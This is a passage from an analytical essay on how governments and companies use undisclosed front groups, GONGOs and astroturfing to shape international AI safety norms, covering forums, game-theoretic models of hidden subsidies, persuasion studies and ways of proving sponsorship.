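# How governments and companies use nominally independent bodies to shape international AI safety norms

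## What is an unattributed intermediary, and where are AI safety norms made?

An AI safety norm is a shared expectation about how governments and companies should behave when they develop, test or use AI systems that could do serious harm. For example, developers are expected to test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Few norms have the force of a treaty. Most appear in summit declarations, UN resolutions, technical standards or company pledges. Diplomats, officials and company staff settle the wording in a fairly small number of forums. Charities, universities, trade associations and research institutes also take part, and the other participants often treat them as independent.

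An intermediary is a body that brings a position into a forum on behalf of a government or firm, or in line with its wishes. The government or firm that founds, funds or directs the body is its sponsor. The intermediary is unattributed if the other participants do not know about the sponsor.

In an invented example, the industry ministry of a country with one large AI developer wants the next AI summit to leave safety testing to each developer's home government. If its diplomats proposed this themselves, the other delegations would see at once whom it helps. So a foundation close to the ministry funds a small research centre, and a ministry official edits the centre's drafts without disclosing it. The centre publishes a paper recommending that testing should "respect national competence" and submits it to the summit host's public consultation. A university group and a charity, both unaware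 of the ministry's role, cite the paper in their own submissions. The host's staff then write in their summary of the consultation that civil society favours national competence. The phrase enters the draft declaration, and in the closed session the ministry's diplomats say they can accept it.

The other delegations do not know that an interested ministry helped shape the centre's paper. They would have wanted to know this when they weighed the paper, even if all its arguments are sound. A company could do the same, with its policy department in place of the ministry and a friendly association in place of the foundation.

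### Fronts, GONGOs and astroturfing

The research centre in that story is a front organisation, meaning that it claims to be independent but takes direction from a sponsor it does not disclose. Tobacco researchers use the term more widely. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* defines a front group as any organisation or coalition that tobacco companies created or funded, usually with ties that they hide or play down. That definition is sensible for a health official deciding whom to distrust, but it is too broad for judging a particular group, because a grant does not show whether the donor told anyone what to write. The National Smokers' Alliance is easier to judge because, as *Corporate practices and health* recounts, the public relations company Burson-Marsteller developed it on behalf of the cigarette maker Philip Morris, so there was no earlier, independent body for the money to influence.

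A GONGO is a government-organised non-governmental organisation. The columnist Moisés Naím popularised the problem in a 2007 essay, *What Is a GONGO?* Naím describes governments that fund and control NGOs, "often stealthily", and complains that the GONGOs of repressive regimes lobby the United Nations while posing as citizens' groups. The essay also covers the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US government funds openly to support democratic groups abroad. Naím disclosed sitting on its board and defended its decisions as transparent and its directors as independent, but then asked why anyone should take a board member's word for it. Naím proposed an independent rating system for NGOs, modelled on credit ratings.

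If the category can hold both a secret arm of a dictatorship and a body with published accounts, it needs subdividing. Hasmath, Hildebrandt and Hsu (2019), in *Conceptualizing Government-Organized Non-Governmental Organizations*, object that earlier writers cared too much about who founded an organisation and too little about what it does now. They sort organisations by two things, origin and the present strength of government ties:

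- The Chinese-Africa People's Friendship Association has a government origin and strong ties, and depends wholly on state money.
- The March of Dimes, an American health charity, began in Franklin Roosevelt's White House and later went its own way.
- CARE in Britain started outside government but now has strong ties to it. Public funding made up 46 per cent of its income in the year to June 2015.
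- Oxfam stands for the traditional NGO, with no government origin and weak ties.

An organisation's origin is fixed, but its ties can tighten or loosen. Hasmath and colleagues concede that nobody can yet measure the strength of those ties precisely. They also discuss Germany's six party foundations, such as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, which receive state subsidies, align with particular parties and run offices around the world. Foreign officials who meet them can easily find out who they are dealing with. Readers can therefore infer something about an organisation's origin from the term GONGO, but not whether it deceives anyone.

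*Keeping it Authentic* (2024) defines astroturfing, which is named after a brand of artificial grass, as planned activity by a hidden group that creates a false sense of a spontaneous grassroots movement. It fakes the number of supporters, whereas a front fakes independence. One sponsor can do both by setting up a front that produces thousands of letters from apparently unconnected citizens. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) says the audience loses the "who" and the "why" of a message, and warns that generative AI makes such letters cheaper to produce. It cites a study in which American state legislators could not tell AI-written emails from human ones.

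### Control and disclosure

An organization's origin and ties are useful to a student of civil society, but a delegate at a summit more immediately needs to know who decided what the speaker would say and whether the audience has been told. These two factors vary independently, so combining them gives four extreme cases.

| | The audience knows of the link | The audience knows of no link |
|---|---|---|
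| The sponsor decides the message | Open lobbying: a company's own lobbyist, or a trade association speaking for its named members | Covert front: a body that claims independence and takes instructions |
| The body decides its own message | Openly state-funded institute: public money on the accounts, researchers who choose their conclusions | Independent ally: a group that reached the same view by itself and has little or nothing to disclose |

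Only the covert front, in the top right corner of the grid, is deceptive. A lobbyist takes instructions, but everyone can discount for that. A publicly funded institute may lean towards its funder, perhaps without noticing, but a reader who has seen its accounts can allow for this. Accusers are most often wrong about the independent ally, which can look exactly like a covert front from outside because it takes the same position, uses the same phrases and has no visible sponsor. Many people support or oppose a given safety rule for their own reasons, so a group's agreement with a government doesn't show where the group belongs on the grid.

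Real organisations also sit between the corners. A group might take a company's money without disclosing it and still write what it believes. Readers would be right to resent the secrecy, but the group is not a mouthpiece. Or a government might use money and access to encourage a willing body while leaving it free to refuse, which political scientists call orchestration. Disclosure also comes in degrees. A body can honestly declare a grant on page 40 of its annual report, then have a representative speak at a summit where most of the audience doesn't know about the grant because neither the body's name nor the speaker's badge hints at it.

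### How a norm forms

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that some kind of conduct is right or wrong. They nearly always work from an organisation, either one they founded for the purpose or an existing one with its own agenda. If they persuade enough governments, the norm passes a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. States adopt the norm because their peers have and because they want to look respectable at home and abroad. In the third stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm; hardly anyone today, for example, debates whether slavery is useful.

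Women's suffrage spread slowly at first and then quickly. Twenty countries gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country acted without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so without such pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink roughly estimate that a norm seldom reaches its tipping point before a third of all countries have accepted it. They add that some countries count for more than others, above all those whose support the norm needs to achieve its purpose. For rules on the most advanced AI, the United States and China are the obvious candidates.

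On this account, non-state bodies matter most while a norm is emerging, because they can name the problem and supply the first wording when few governments have a settled view. They matter again later as monitors. The Red Cross, for example, went on teaching armies the laws of war long after states had signed the first Geneva Convention. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that early campaigners are motivated largely by empathy, altruism and belief in the cause. Officials who meet a campaign group usually assume it has these motives, and a front group exploits that assumption.

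Most AI norms are still young. *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), repeats a 2024 UN count in which the members of the G7 group of rich democracies had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none. Chesterman discloses that he was principal researcher for the UN body that published the count. The essay also traces the norm that has been in the making longest, the one on autonomous weapons. A group of academics and campaigners formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control around 2009, Human Rights Watch published a report against "killer robots" in 2012, and a UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium in 2013. By 2014, non-state bodies arguing in their own names had brought the topic before the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional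 Weapons. States have discussed it in one form or another ever since, but Chesterman notes that those best able to deploy such weapons have been the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments.

### Who may speak in which forum

That sequence, with outsiders first and states afterwards, recurs across AI diplomacy. Michal Natorski, a political scientist at Maastricht University, followed the main processes until mid-2025, partly through interviews and by attending meetings. His *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that non-state bodies typically come in at the consultation stage, while states set the agenda, negotiate the commitments and decide how to carry them out. The early stage can still produce a lot of text. An expert group wrote the input document for the AI recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries,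 and government committees then reworked it. Governments nominated the experts, as did industry, trade unions, academia and civil society to a lesser extent. The Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, also consulted widely on its AI convention, but the observers had to leave after the United States asked for the most sensitive negotiations to be held in private.

Only governments sign the final declarations at the AI summits. The first declaration, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, had 28 signatories, including the United States and China. More than 60 endorsed the Paris statement of February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Companies, academics and NGOs attend at the invitation of the host government, which prepares the texts. Companies may also sign their own documents, as a group of Korean and global technology companies did when they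 adopted a separate business pledge at Seoul in 2024. A company that wants a sentence in the leaders' declaration has to go through a government or someone the host listens to.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is more open. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, together with an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. Governments and other stakeholders meet once a year, starting with a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue covers the safe development of AI, gaps in capacity between countries and the compatibility of national rules, but not military uses. Company executives had already spoken at its launch in September 2025. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, records that Microsoft's president called for investment in poorer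 countries, while Meta urged governments to follow America's AI Action Plan. Both firms spoke under their own names, so listeners knew which company's interests each speaker represented.

The scientific panel, which first convened in July 2026, is more delicate because its authority depends on its members' independence. According to CSIS, many Western governments wanted merit-based selection and an expert-driven process, while many developing countries insisted on states' right to shape the panel. Each side could say it was guarding against capture, by governments in one case and by rich countries' institutions in the other.

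Elsewhere at the UN, NGOs may attend and speak if they hold consultative status, a form of accreditation. Their influence on resolutions is hard to trace. Natorski observes that the involvement of outsiders in the General Assembly's work on AI usually remains undisclosed. So even a scrupulously open organisation may leave no public record of which phrase it supplied, and anyone looking for a hidden sponsor starts with very little evidence.

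AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that study or test the risks of advanced AI. Several countries set them up after the Bletchley summit, and in 2024 they formed an international network. Its members are the public institutes, which work together mostly on technical questions, such as how to test a model and what counts as a worrying result. Outside researchers and AI companies can contribute methods, data and access to models, all of which may influence testing norms without any public advocacy. The network is also subject to politics, and Britain and the United States have both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

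The members of the International Organization for Standardization are national standards organisations, which send experts to the committees that draft its standards. Many of these experts work for companies, so a firm's engineer can draft a standard as part of a national delegation. Standards can have legal effect in Europe, where a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with EU law. China has invested heavily in standards work in recent years, with mixed results according to CSIS.

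Talks on military AI run on separate tracks, including the expert group on autonomous weapons and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first summit, at The Hague in 2023, drew delegations from about 80 countries and more than 2,000 participants, including companies and civil society groups. The Dutch hosts had prepared and negotiated the joint text before it opened. South Korea drafted the text for the 2024 summit after consulting other governments. The United States admitted only states to its own initiative, a political declaration on military AI that had 58 endorsements by the end of 2024.

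Companies and NGOs have no vote in any of these intergovernmental forums, but they can supply the ideas and wording that delegates bring with them. An unattributed intermediary would have the most to gain in the consultations and expert groups. Governments can vote, and they can also create their own forums.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has done that openly. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed "on behalf of the Chinese government", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The other founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. WAICO is meant to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and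 fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. President Xi Jinping called it a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and described WAICO as a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). As a state agency, Xinhua has every reason to select the most favourable quotation.

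The agreement describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization". That independence may be limited, since China proposed the body, hosts its headquarters and probably has more influence there than Laos. But WAICO's members are governments and its origin is public, so a diplomat who receives a WAICO proposal can ask how far it reflects Beijing's wishes and discount it accordingly. WAICO therefore belongs on the left-hand side of the grid. How high up it belongs depends on how much China comes to control its decisions, which cannot be known from the founding documents.

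Membership has grown quickly. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026), and membership reached 38 within about a month of the founding, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The United States also responded as a state, with the State Department drafting a letter that warned the 35 signatories of an American-backed statement on AI against "duplicative initiatives". The draft did not name WAICO, and officials had still not sent it in August.

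Before the signing, Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, expected China to use WAICO to build agreement among members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) also doubted that developing countries would accept the Chinese vision wholesale, and noted that they had not yet backed the new institution. The signatures have made that last point out of date, though joining an organisation does not mean voting with its host. On the other side of the grid, Basu claims that Chinese-backed companies, academics and GONGOs are filling the space left as Washington withdraws from international bodies, but without naming any of them.

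## Why speak through another body, and when does it persuade?

A sponsor that has its own representatives but also pays for an intermediary must want something those representatives cannot provide. China can put its views on AI to other governments through WAICO or its own diplomats. A large AI company has executives who speak at summits and a policy department that writes submissions.

### What the sponsor wants

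The most obvious reason to speak through another body is credibility, because people discount a claim if the person making it stands to gain from it. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2024) surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans, and found that on average they value a research paper less when its authors have a financial, professional or ideological stake in the results. An AI developer that argues against mandatory testing can expect a similar discount, even if its argument is right. If the developer pays a university institute to make the same argument, the institute can avoid the discount as long as readers don't know about the payment.

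Deniability matters when a position would embarrass the sponsor. PR Watch's *Attack of the Living Front Groups*, a guide from a group that monitors the public relations industry, describes how a front can make statements that a company cannot, and shield the company from responsibility for them. Similarly, a foreign ministry that officially welcomes international testing of AI models might be glad if a friendly institute called the tests a pretext for espionage.

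A sponsor may also want access to discussions that exclude it. An expert who shares a company's views may advise a delegation in a summit's closed session, and a government-funded NGO can respond to a consultation as a member of civil society.

Speaking through another body can also make a position appear widely supported. *Astroturf* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) reproduces an account of how Davies Communications, an American public relations firm, produced "grassroots" letters. Its staff telephoned people and offered to write a letter for anyone who was too busy. They handwrote some letters, using "little kitty cat stationery" if the sender was an elderly woman, and varied the stamps and envelopes. Foreign governments can buy the appearance of support too. According to PR Watch, Citizens for a Free Kuwait purported to represent American citizens, but Kuwait's royal family supplied almost all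 of its money.

Finally, a sponsor can try out a position without committing itself. Suppose an institute proposes that countries share reports of dangerous model behaviour. If rival governments react angrily, the ministry behind the institute can drop the idea without a public retreat. If they show interest, its diplomats can take it up. This doesn't depend much on deception, because it can work even when the other side guesses where the idea came from, as long as nobody has to answer for it officially.

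No single intermediary suits all of these purposes. A famous research institute lends the most credibility, but it has its own opinions and a reputation to protect, which limits what it will say for a sponsor. A group that the sponsor has just set up will say whatever the sponsor likes, but it is too little known to lend much credibility.

### Laundering and orchestration

Political scientists first studied this problem in large, fairly open organisations. In *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) argued that one benefit states gain from working through such bodies is what they called laundering. An action that others would resent from a particular state becomes acceptable when it comes through a seemingly independent organisation. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015), in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, repeat an example from the earlier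 article: a state will more readily accept assistance from the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund than from its former colonial ruler or the dominant power in its region.

Nobody in this example has to lie, since the World Bank's member governments are publicly known. But the organisation needs some real independence. Abbott and colleagues point out that countries accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency only if they don't regard the agency as the tool of one state. An international body that inspected AI developers would presumably have to meet the same condition.

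The independence that makes a body persuasive also allows it to disagree with its sponsor. Abbott and colleagues distinguish two ways of working through others. In delegation, a principal gives an agent authority to act on its behalf, pays it, monitors it and can dismiss it. In orchestration, the sponsor cannot command the body, so it looks for one that already shares its goal and offers it help. The help may be material, such as money or staff, or it may be guidance, formal approval or political endorsement. The sponsor gains some influence by attaching conditions to its help and by shaping how the body defines the problem.

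An orchestrator gives up the power to compel the body it works through. Abbott and colleagues describe how European governments encouraged mergers among their domestic banks in the 1990s, hoping to create national champions that foreigners could not take over. Once this help had made the banks large and international, they depended less on their home governments, and many lobbied for European supervision instead.

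The sponsor also has to choose an intermediary that shares its convictions, and that intermediary may be ineffective. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors who wanted ethnic reconciliation found willing partners in multi-ethnic NGOs, but these had little political influence because both sides despised them for refusing to take sides. Even a willing intermediary will rarely accept heavy losses for the sponsor's benefit. An AI research institute might accept a ministry's grant and suggested topics, but refuse to defend a claim that would ruin its reputation among other researchers.

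Abbott and colleagues expect authoritarian governments to prefer bodies they can command, even if that means abandoning some goals, and democracies to orchestrate more. Democratic governments face more people who can block a formal decision, and informal support attracts less attention from them. Governments that want deniability also have reason to orchestrate. Abbott and colleagues cite the separatists in eastern Ukraine, who were useful to Moscow in 2014 only as long as people did not believe it was directing them. They offer these cases as illustrations, so the theory suggests what to expect but provides little evidence of how common each arrangement is. If it holds for AI diplomacy, an investigator would find instructions more often in the files of an authoritarian government's intermediaries than in those of a democracy's, which might contain only grants, invitations and evidence of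 a shared outlook. These are hard to distinguish from ordinary agreement.

A front organisation lets a sponsor avoid the trade-off between controlling a body and keeping it credible. The sponsor hides its control so that the audience trusts the body as if it were independent, but it risks being exposed.

### What a hidden subsidy does to the message

The economists Lyon and Maxwell used game theory to study what happens when a firm secretly pays a sympathetic group to speak. In their main example, a firm wants a permit to build a factory. An official must decide how strict the permit's conditions will be, and an interest group may or may not lobby.

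The factory's true harm, θ, is either low or high, and the official initially considers these equally likely. She chooses the permit's strictness, p, and her payoff is −(p − θ)², so she wants the strictness to match the harm. Without further information, she sets it halfway between the two possible values. The firm's payoff is −βp², where β reflects how much strict rules hurt it. This payoff doesn't depend on the harm, so the firm would ask for leniency in either case, and the official learns nothing from its request.

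The group knows the harm and cares about it. Its payoff is −(p − θ − δ)² − l, where δ is its bias and l is the cost of lobbying, which it pays only if it lobbies. A group that sympathises with the firm has a negative δ and always wants somewhat milder conditions than the official does. If lobbying were free, a strongly biased group would always claim that the harm was low, and the official would ignore it. A cost can make the group believable, because it will then lobby only when the matter is important enough to it.

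As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the harm is either 2 or 4, the group's bias is −1.5, lobbying costs 4 and β is 1. Suppose also that the official treats lobbying as a sign of low harm and silence as a sign of high harm.

- If the harm is 2, the group would ideally like a strictness of 0.5. It loses 2.25 from a strictness of 2 and 12.25 from a strictness of 4. Lobbying gains it 10 for a cost of 4, so it lobbies.
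- If the harm is 4, the group would ideally like 2.5. It loses 0.25 from a strictness of 2 and 2.25 from a strictness of 4. Lobbying would gain it only 2 for a cost of 4, so it stays at home.

The official's reading is therefore correct, and she sets the right conditions both times, even though the group is biased and she knows it.

Suppose the firm learns that the harm is 4. The group needs only 2 more to make lobbying worthwhile, so a secret payment of slightly more than 2 will bring it to the hearing. An official who doesn't suspect the payment would then set a strictness of 2 instead of 4, reducing the firm's loss from 16 to 4.

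If an official knows that firms do this but cannot detect the payments, she will see the group at every hearing and set a strictness of 3 each time, which is too strict for the harmless factory and too lenient for the harmful one. The firm also loses when the harm really is low, because the group's honest testimony would have earned it a strictness of 2. The official no longer holds a false belief, but she is worse off because she can no longer learn from the group's testimony whether the harm is low.

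Lyon and Maxwell then let the official audit some of the groups. An audit always reveals a subsidy if there is one, but the cost of auditing rises ever more steeply as she covers more groups. Sometimes her best choice is to audit enough to deter the firm. When the firm has a lot at stake, or the group needs only a very small payment, deterrence can become too expensive, and she will tolerate some astroturfing.

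Compulsory disclosure would help her in either situation. If the firm had to publish its payments, she could tell paid testimony from unpaid and set the right conditions every time, without paying for audits. This assumes that firms comply, which needs to be checked against evidence on actual disclosure laws.

Even perfect disclosure would leave the firm with two other methods. In one, which Lyon and Maxwell call the bear hug, the firm openly pays a group, perhaps even an opponent, to lobby either always or never. The official can see the payment, but she can no longer learn anything from whether the group lobbies, because the group isn't choosing freely. The firm gains because it prefers a sure, middling outcome to a gamble. With the numbers above, a strictness of 3 gives it a loss of 9, while an even chance of 2 or 4 gives it an average loss of 10.

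The bear hug works only if the firm doesn't yet know the true harm, since otherwise the official could infer the harm from whether the firm paid. Lyon and Maxwell therefore expect it where there is real scientific uncertainty, and give the future effects of global warming as an example. The long-term risks of advanced AI are also uncertain, so by this reasoning an official should ask how open grants from AI developers affect the groups that receive them, as well as looking for secret grants.

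The other method is self-regulation, in which the firm reduces the worst possible harm just enough that the group no longer finds it worthwhile to lobby. The official gets a safer factory but less information. In the model, she is better off than under the bear hug but worse off than if she had known everything. Voluntary safety pledges by AI companies could have a similar mixed effect.

The group in this model is more independent than a front organisation. Its views are sincere, and the firm pays it only to speak when it would otherwise have kept quiet. Lyon and Maxwell's real examples are often closer to a front. People for the West!, which called itself a grassroots campaign for western communities, got 96 per cent of its 1992 funding from corporate sponsors. These included mining companies that wanted to keep a law allowing them to buy public land for $5 an acre, and the group's chair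 worked for another mining company. An AI summit also has dozens of decision-makers and many groups, unlike a permit hearing. Lyon and Maxwell briefly consider several groups and conclude that subsidies cost more as the number of groups grows, because the firm may have to pay each of them.

### How suspicion devalues honest bodies

A simpler calculation, again with invented numbers, shows what happens to bodies that have taken no money. A delegate gives a proposed AI safety rule a 0.4 probability of being good. An expert body then endorses it. An honest body endorses 80 per cent of good proposals and, by mistake, 20 per cent of bad ones, while a front endorses everything its sponsor puts forward.

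Suppose first that the delegate is sure the body is honest. Of 100 such proposals, 40 are good, and the body endorses 32 of them. It also endorses 12 of the 60 bad ones. So 32 of the 44 endorsed proposals are good, and an endorsement raises the delegate's belief that a proposal is good from 0.40 to 0.73.

If the delegate thinks the body is as likely to be a front as to be independent, the chance of an endorsement becomes 0.9 for a good proposal (the average of 0.8 and 1) and 0.6 for a bad one (the average of 0.2 and 1). Then 36 good proposals and 36 bad ones receive endorsements, and the delegate's belief rises only to 0.50. If the delegate is certain that the body is a front, its endorsement carries no information and the belief stays at 0.40.

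| Delegate's probability, before the endorsement, that the body is a front | Belief after the endorsement that the proposal is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 |

If a delegate thinks the body has an even chance of being a front, its endorsement loses about 70 per cent of its effect. The loss is more than half because a front endorses more often than an honest body does, so hearing the endorsement should raise the delegate's probability that the body is a front from 0.5 to 0.69.

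Fronts therefore hurt honest bodies. If the delegate cannot tell the two apart, an honest body's careful endorsement moves the delegate's belief to 0.50 instead of 0.73, and the body may lose an argument it deserved to win. The front benefits from the same confusion, since its worthless endorsement moves the belief from 0.40 to 0.50. If the delegate has never considered that the body might be a front, the front's endorsement moves the belief to 0.73.

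In this example, only an honest body ever refuses to endorse, so a refusal lowers the delegate's belief to 0.14, however suspicious the delegate was beforehand. An expert body that has publicly rejected proposals from its own funders has therefore given delegates a good reason to believe it. This evidence is imperfect, because a sponsor could let its front oppose a few unimportant proposals for show.

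*Poisoning the Well* reports two survey experiments on whether real people generalise their suspicion in this way. Participants learned that a local advocacy organisation was secretly a front, for a corporation in one experiment and for a think tank in the other. The sponsor's reputation was described as high, described as low or left unspecified. In both experiments, the revelation significantly lowered trust in advocacy groups overall, including uninvolved groups.

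A sponsor can benefit from distrust even when its own front persuades nobody. If most independent experts favour a safety rule, an opponent of the rule is better off when delegates stop listening to experts. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, in *Merchants of Doubt*, model the direct version of this tactic, in which industry-backed groups try to undermine the credibility of NGOs that communicate science to policymakers. Falsely accusing a group of being a front can do the same damage as a true accusation, because delegates respond to how likely they think the accusation is to be true.

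### Experiments on persuasion

*Reading the Fine Print*, a study of campaign finance disclosure, summarizes several experiments with advertisements about election candidates and reports that groups voters have never heard of tend to be persuasive. Such groups often choose names that suggest a citizens' movement, like "Californians Against Higher Taxes".

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, tested whether front-group campaigns persuade people and what happens when the groups are exposed. The 204 participants, students at three universities in the American Midwest, took part in four sessions over four weeks. The researchers used three real groups: the National Wetlands Coalition, Citizens for Better Medicare and Keep America Beautiful. Each group's name suggested an aim, but the group opposed government action to achieve it. Every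 student initially favoured the government action in question.

In the second week, 116 of the students read a general warning about front groups, which the researchers attributed to an invented group called Citizens for Corporate Responsibility. The other 88 read an unrelated article about swearing in politics. In the third week, everyone read a press release from one of the three groups. In the fourth, they read a news story that exposed the group and named Exxon-Mobil, Merck or Pepsi-Cola as a corporate sponsor.

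On a scale from 1 to 7, average support for government action fell from 5.57 to 5.31 after the press release and recovered to 5.52 after the exposure. The first change was statistically significant but small, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation. Reputations changed more than support did. The front groups' average credibility rose from 4.78 to 5.15 and then fell to 4.18, while the sponsors' credibility ended at 4.63, about half a point below its starting level. The warning helped a little. After the press release, average support was 5.45 among students who had read the warning and 5.13 among those who had not.

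These results fit the idea that front groups persuade people until they are exposed, but they don't show how much hiding the sponsor contributed. No student read the same press release under Exxon-Mobil's own name, so the arguments alone may have lowered students' opinions. The researchers had also picked students whose opinions were favourable, and people who score high on one test tend to score a little lower on the next anyway. Pfau and colleagues add that students' political attitudes are unusually changeable, which may have exaggerated the effects, and that people seldom read press releases so attentively outside an experiment.

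Diplomats know more about lobbying than students do, and might be harder to persuade. The closest evidence comes from politicians. Cruz, in *Unreliable yet influential?*, surveyed about 300 Chilean representatives in 2022, from local councillors to members of Congress. To encourage frank answers, Cruz asked them how a politician similar to themselves would rate the credibility of six sources on a seven-point scale:

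| Source | Average credibility |
|---|---|
| Academic at a leading Chilean university | 5.9 |
| Government environmental agency | 5.2 |
| Association for Affordable Housing (invented by Cruz) | 5.0 |
| Oceana, a well-known environmental NGO | 4.4 |
| Association of private banks | 3.6 |

The sixth source, a bank workers' union, got 4.9 from left-wing politicians and 3.9 from right-wing ones. The politicians were sceptical of interest groups they recognised, but they rated a group that did not exist almost as highly as a government agency, and the difference was not statistically significant. They might give a new AI policy centre with a neutral name the same benefit of the doubt.

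Cruz then gave the politicians short descriptions of policies, identical except for the source, and asked how far they supported each policy. Information from interest groups was no less persuasive than information from academics or the government, whatever the politician's ideology. The politicians distrusted the groups when asked about them directly, but did not apply that distrust when they judged a policy. The experiments divided only about 300 respondents among different versions, so they could have missed a modest reduction in persuasiveness. Only around 13 per cent of those approached took part, and they may not be typical.

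If Cruz is right, busy officials give little attention to the source, so a sponsor may gain less from hiding its role than the theory suggests. The sponsor would still avoid the backlash that Pfau and colleagues measured when students learned who had paid.

Diplomats differ from both groups of subjects in ways that could make them easier or harder to persuade. Their colleagues check documents, and rival delegations have good reason to point out a hidden sponsor. But a delegate from a small foreign ministry may cover several subjects besides AI and have no time to investigate an unfamiliar institute. Delegates also work under instructions, so their personal opinion of a proposal may not change their country's vote. An intermediary can still be useful to them, because a paper from an apparently independent body lets them cite a respectable reason for a position their government has already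 chosen.

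## How can hidden sponsorship be proved?

Suppose a delegate has time to look into an unfamiliar institute whose paper several governments are citing. She could ask who is behind the institute or whether its paper changed what the governments agreed. People often treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other, even though a front can fail to influence a treaty and a group with no sponsor can rewrite one.

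A bank transfer and an email could settle who was behind the paper, but they wouldn't show whether it affected what the governments agreed. To find that out, the delegate would have to know what the governments would have agreed without the paper, and nobody can observe that.

### Five levels of evidence

Attribution means establishing who is behind a body or a message, and with what confidence. An investigator might establish any of five things about the hypothetical research centre that received a ministry's money through a friendly foundation and let a ministry official edit its drafts.

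| Level | Finding about the centre | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The centre and the ministry both want to leave safety testing to national governments | Whether they have ever been in contact |
| Ties | The centre's director used to work at the ministry | Whether the old job affects what the director writes now |
| Funding | Most of the centre's income comes from the ministry, through the foundation | Whether the ministry set conditions or simply backed people it liked |
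| Direction | A ministry official rewrote the centre's recommendations | Whether the audience knew |
| Concealment | The centre told the summit host that no government had any part in the paper | Whether the paper had any effect |

Most accusations rest on the top rows, because anyone can find agreement by reading the documents, while evidence of direction is usually in private messages. To show that the centre is a front, the investigator must prove both that a sponsor directed its work and that this was concealed.

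Failure to disclose donors is by itself weak evidence of concealment, since a small charity may never have thought to list them on its website. A false answer to a direct question about funding is much stronger evidence, as is a payment routed through a company with no other business.

An investigator who can prove only funding should write that the ministry funds the centre, not that it runs the centre.

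### Charters, accounts and websites

An organisation's charter is an easy place to start. It may show who appoints the board, who can dissolve the organisation and whether its members owe loyalty to a political party. Company and charity registries add the names of founders and directors, and sometimes an address that the organisation shares with a lobbying firm. These records can establish ties and formal control, but a sponsor can evade them by registering the body in a country that requires little disclosure, installing directors who act for someone else, and giving instructions by telephone. A charter can also make an organisation look more closely directed than it is. If nearly every NGO in a country has adopted the same loyalty clause, the clause is a reason to doubt the independence of all of them, but it doesn't show who drafted a particular submission.

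Financial accounts and grant records can show who funded a group. American charitable foundations, for example, must list their grants on their tax forms. A company can keep a payment off those forms by making it from its own budget instead of its foundation's, or it can pay a group's director a consultancy fee. Help in kind, such as seconded staff or free computing, may not look like a grant.

Leaders' other posts show personal ties. Reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) searched biographies and Communist Party websites for officials who also held positions in Chinese NGOs. A current government post is much more informative than a former one, especially in a field as small as AI policy, where people move between companies, institutes and ministries. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mentions Cédric O, a former French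 minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral. His shares give him a financial interest in AI rules, but an investigator would need other evidence to learn what, if anything, he did to influence them. A sponsor that expects such searches can choose a leader with no official post.

An organisation may also describe itself differently to different audiences. ICIJ's reporters compared Chinese and English versions of NGO websites, and used an internet archive to recover pages that the owners had since changed. The charter of the United Nations Association of China requires loyalty to the Party, but its English translation omits the requirement. *UPR Stakeholders' Submissions Flooded with PRC-Sympathetic Reports*, by staff of the CECC, a US congressional commission on China, treats the omission as a sign of deliberate concealment. It is more cautious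 about five other organisations whose English charters were older than the Chinese ones, because the clause might have been new. The comparison therefore works best between texts of the same date, and it would not expose a front organisation that published the same bland text in every language from the beginning.

### Matching texts, dates and accounts

If two organisations submit the same unusual sentence, or the same mistake in a footnote, they probably have a common source. Software can search thousands of documents for such overlaps. Copied text is better evidence of contact than similar opinions are, but the investigator still has to find out who copied whom, and whether both groups used a template that a campaign openly offered its supporters.

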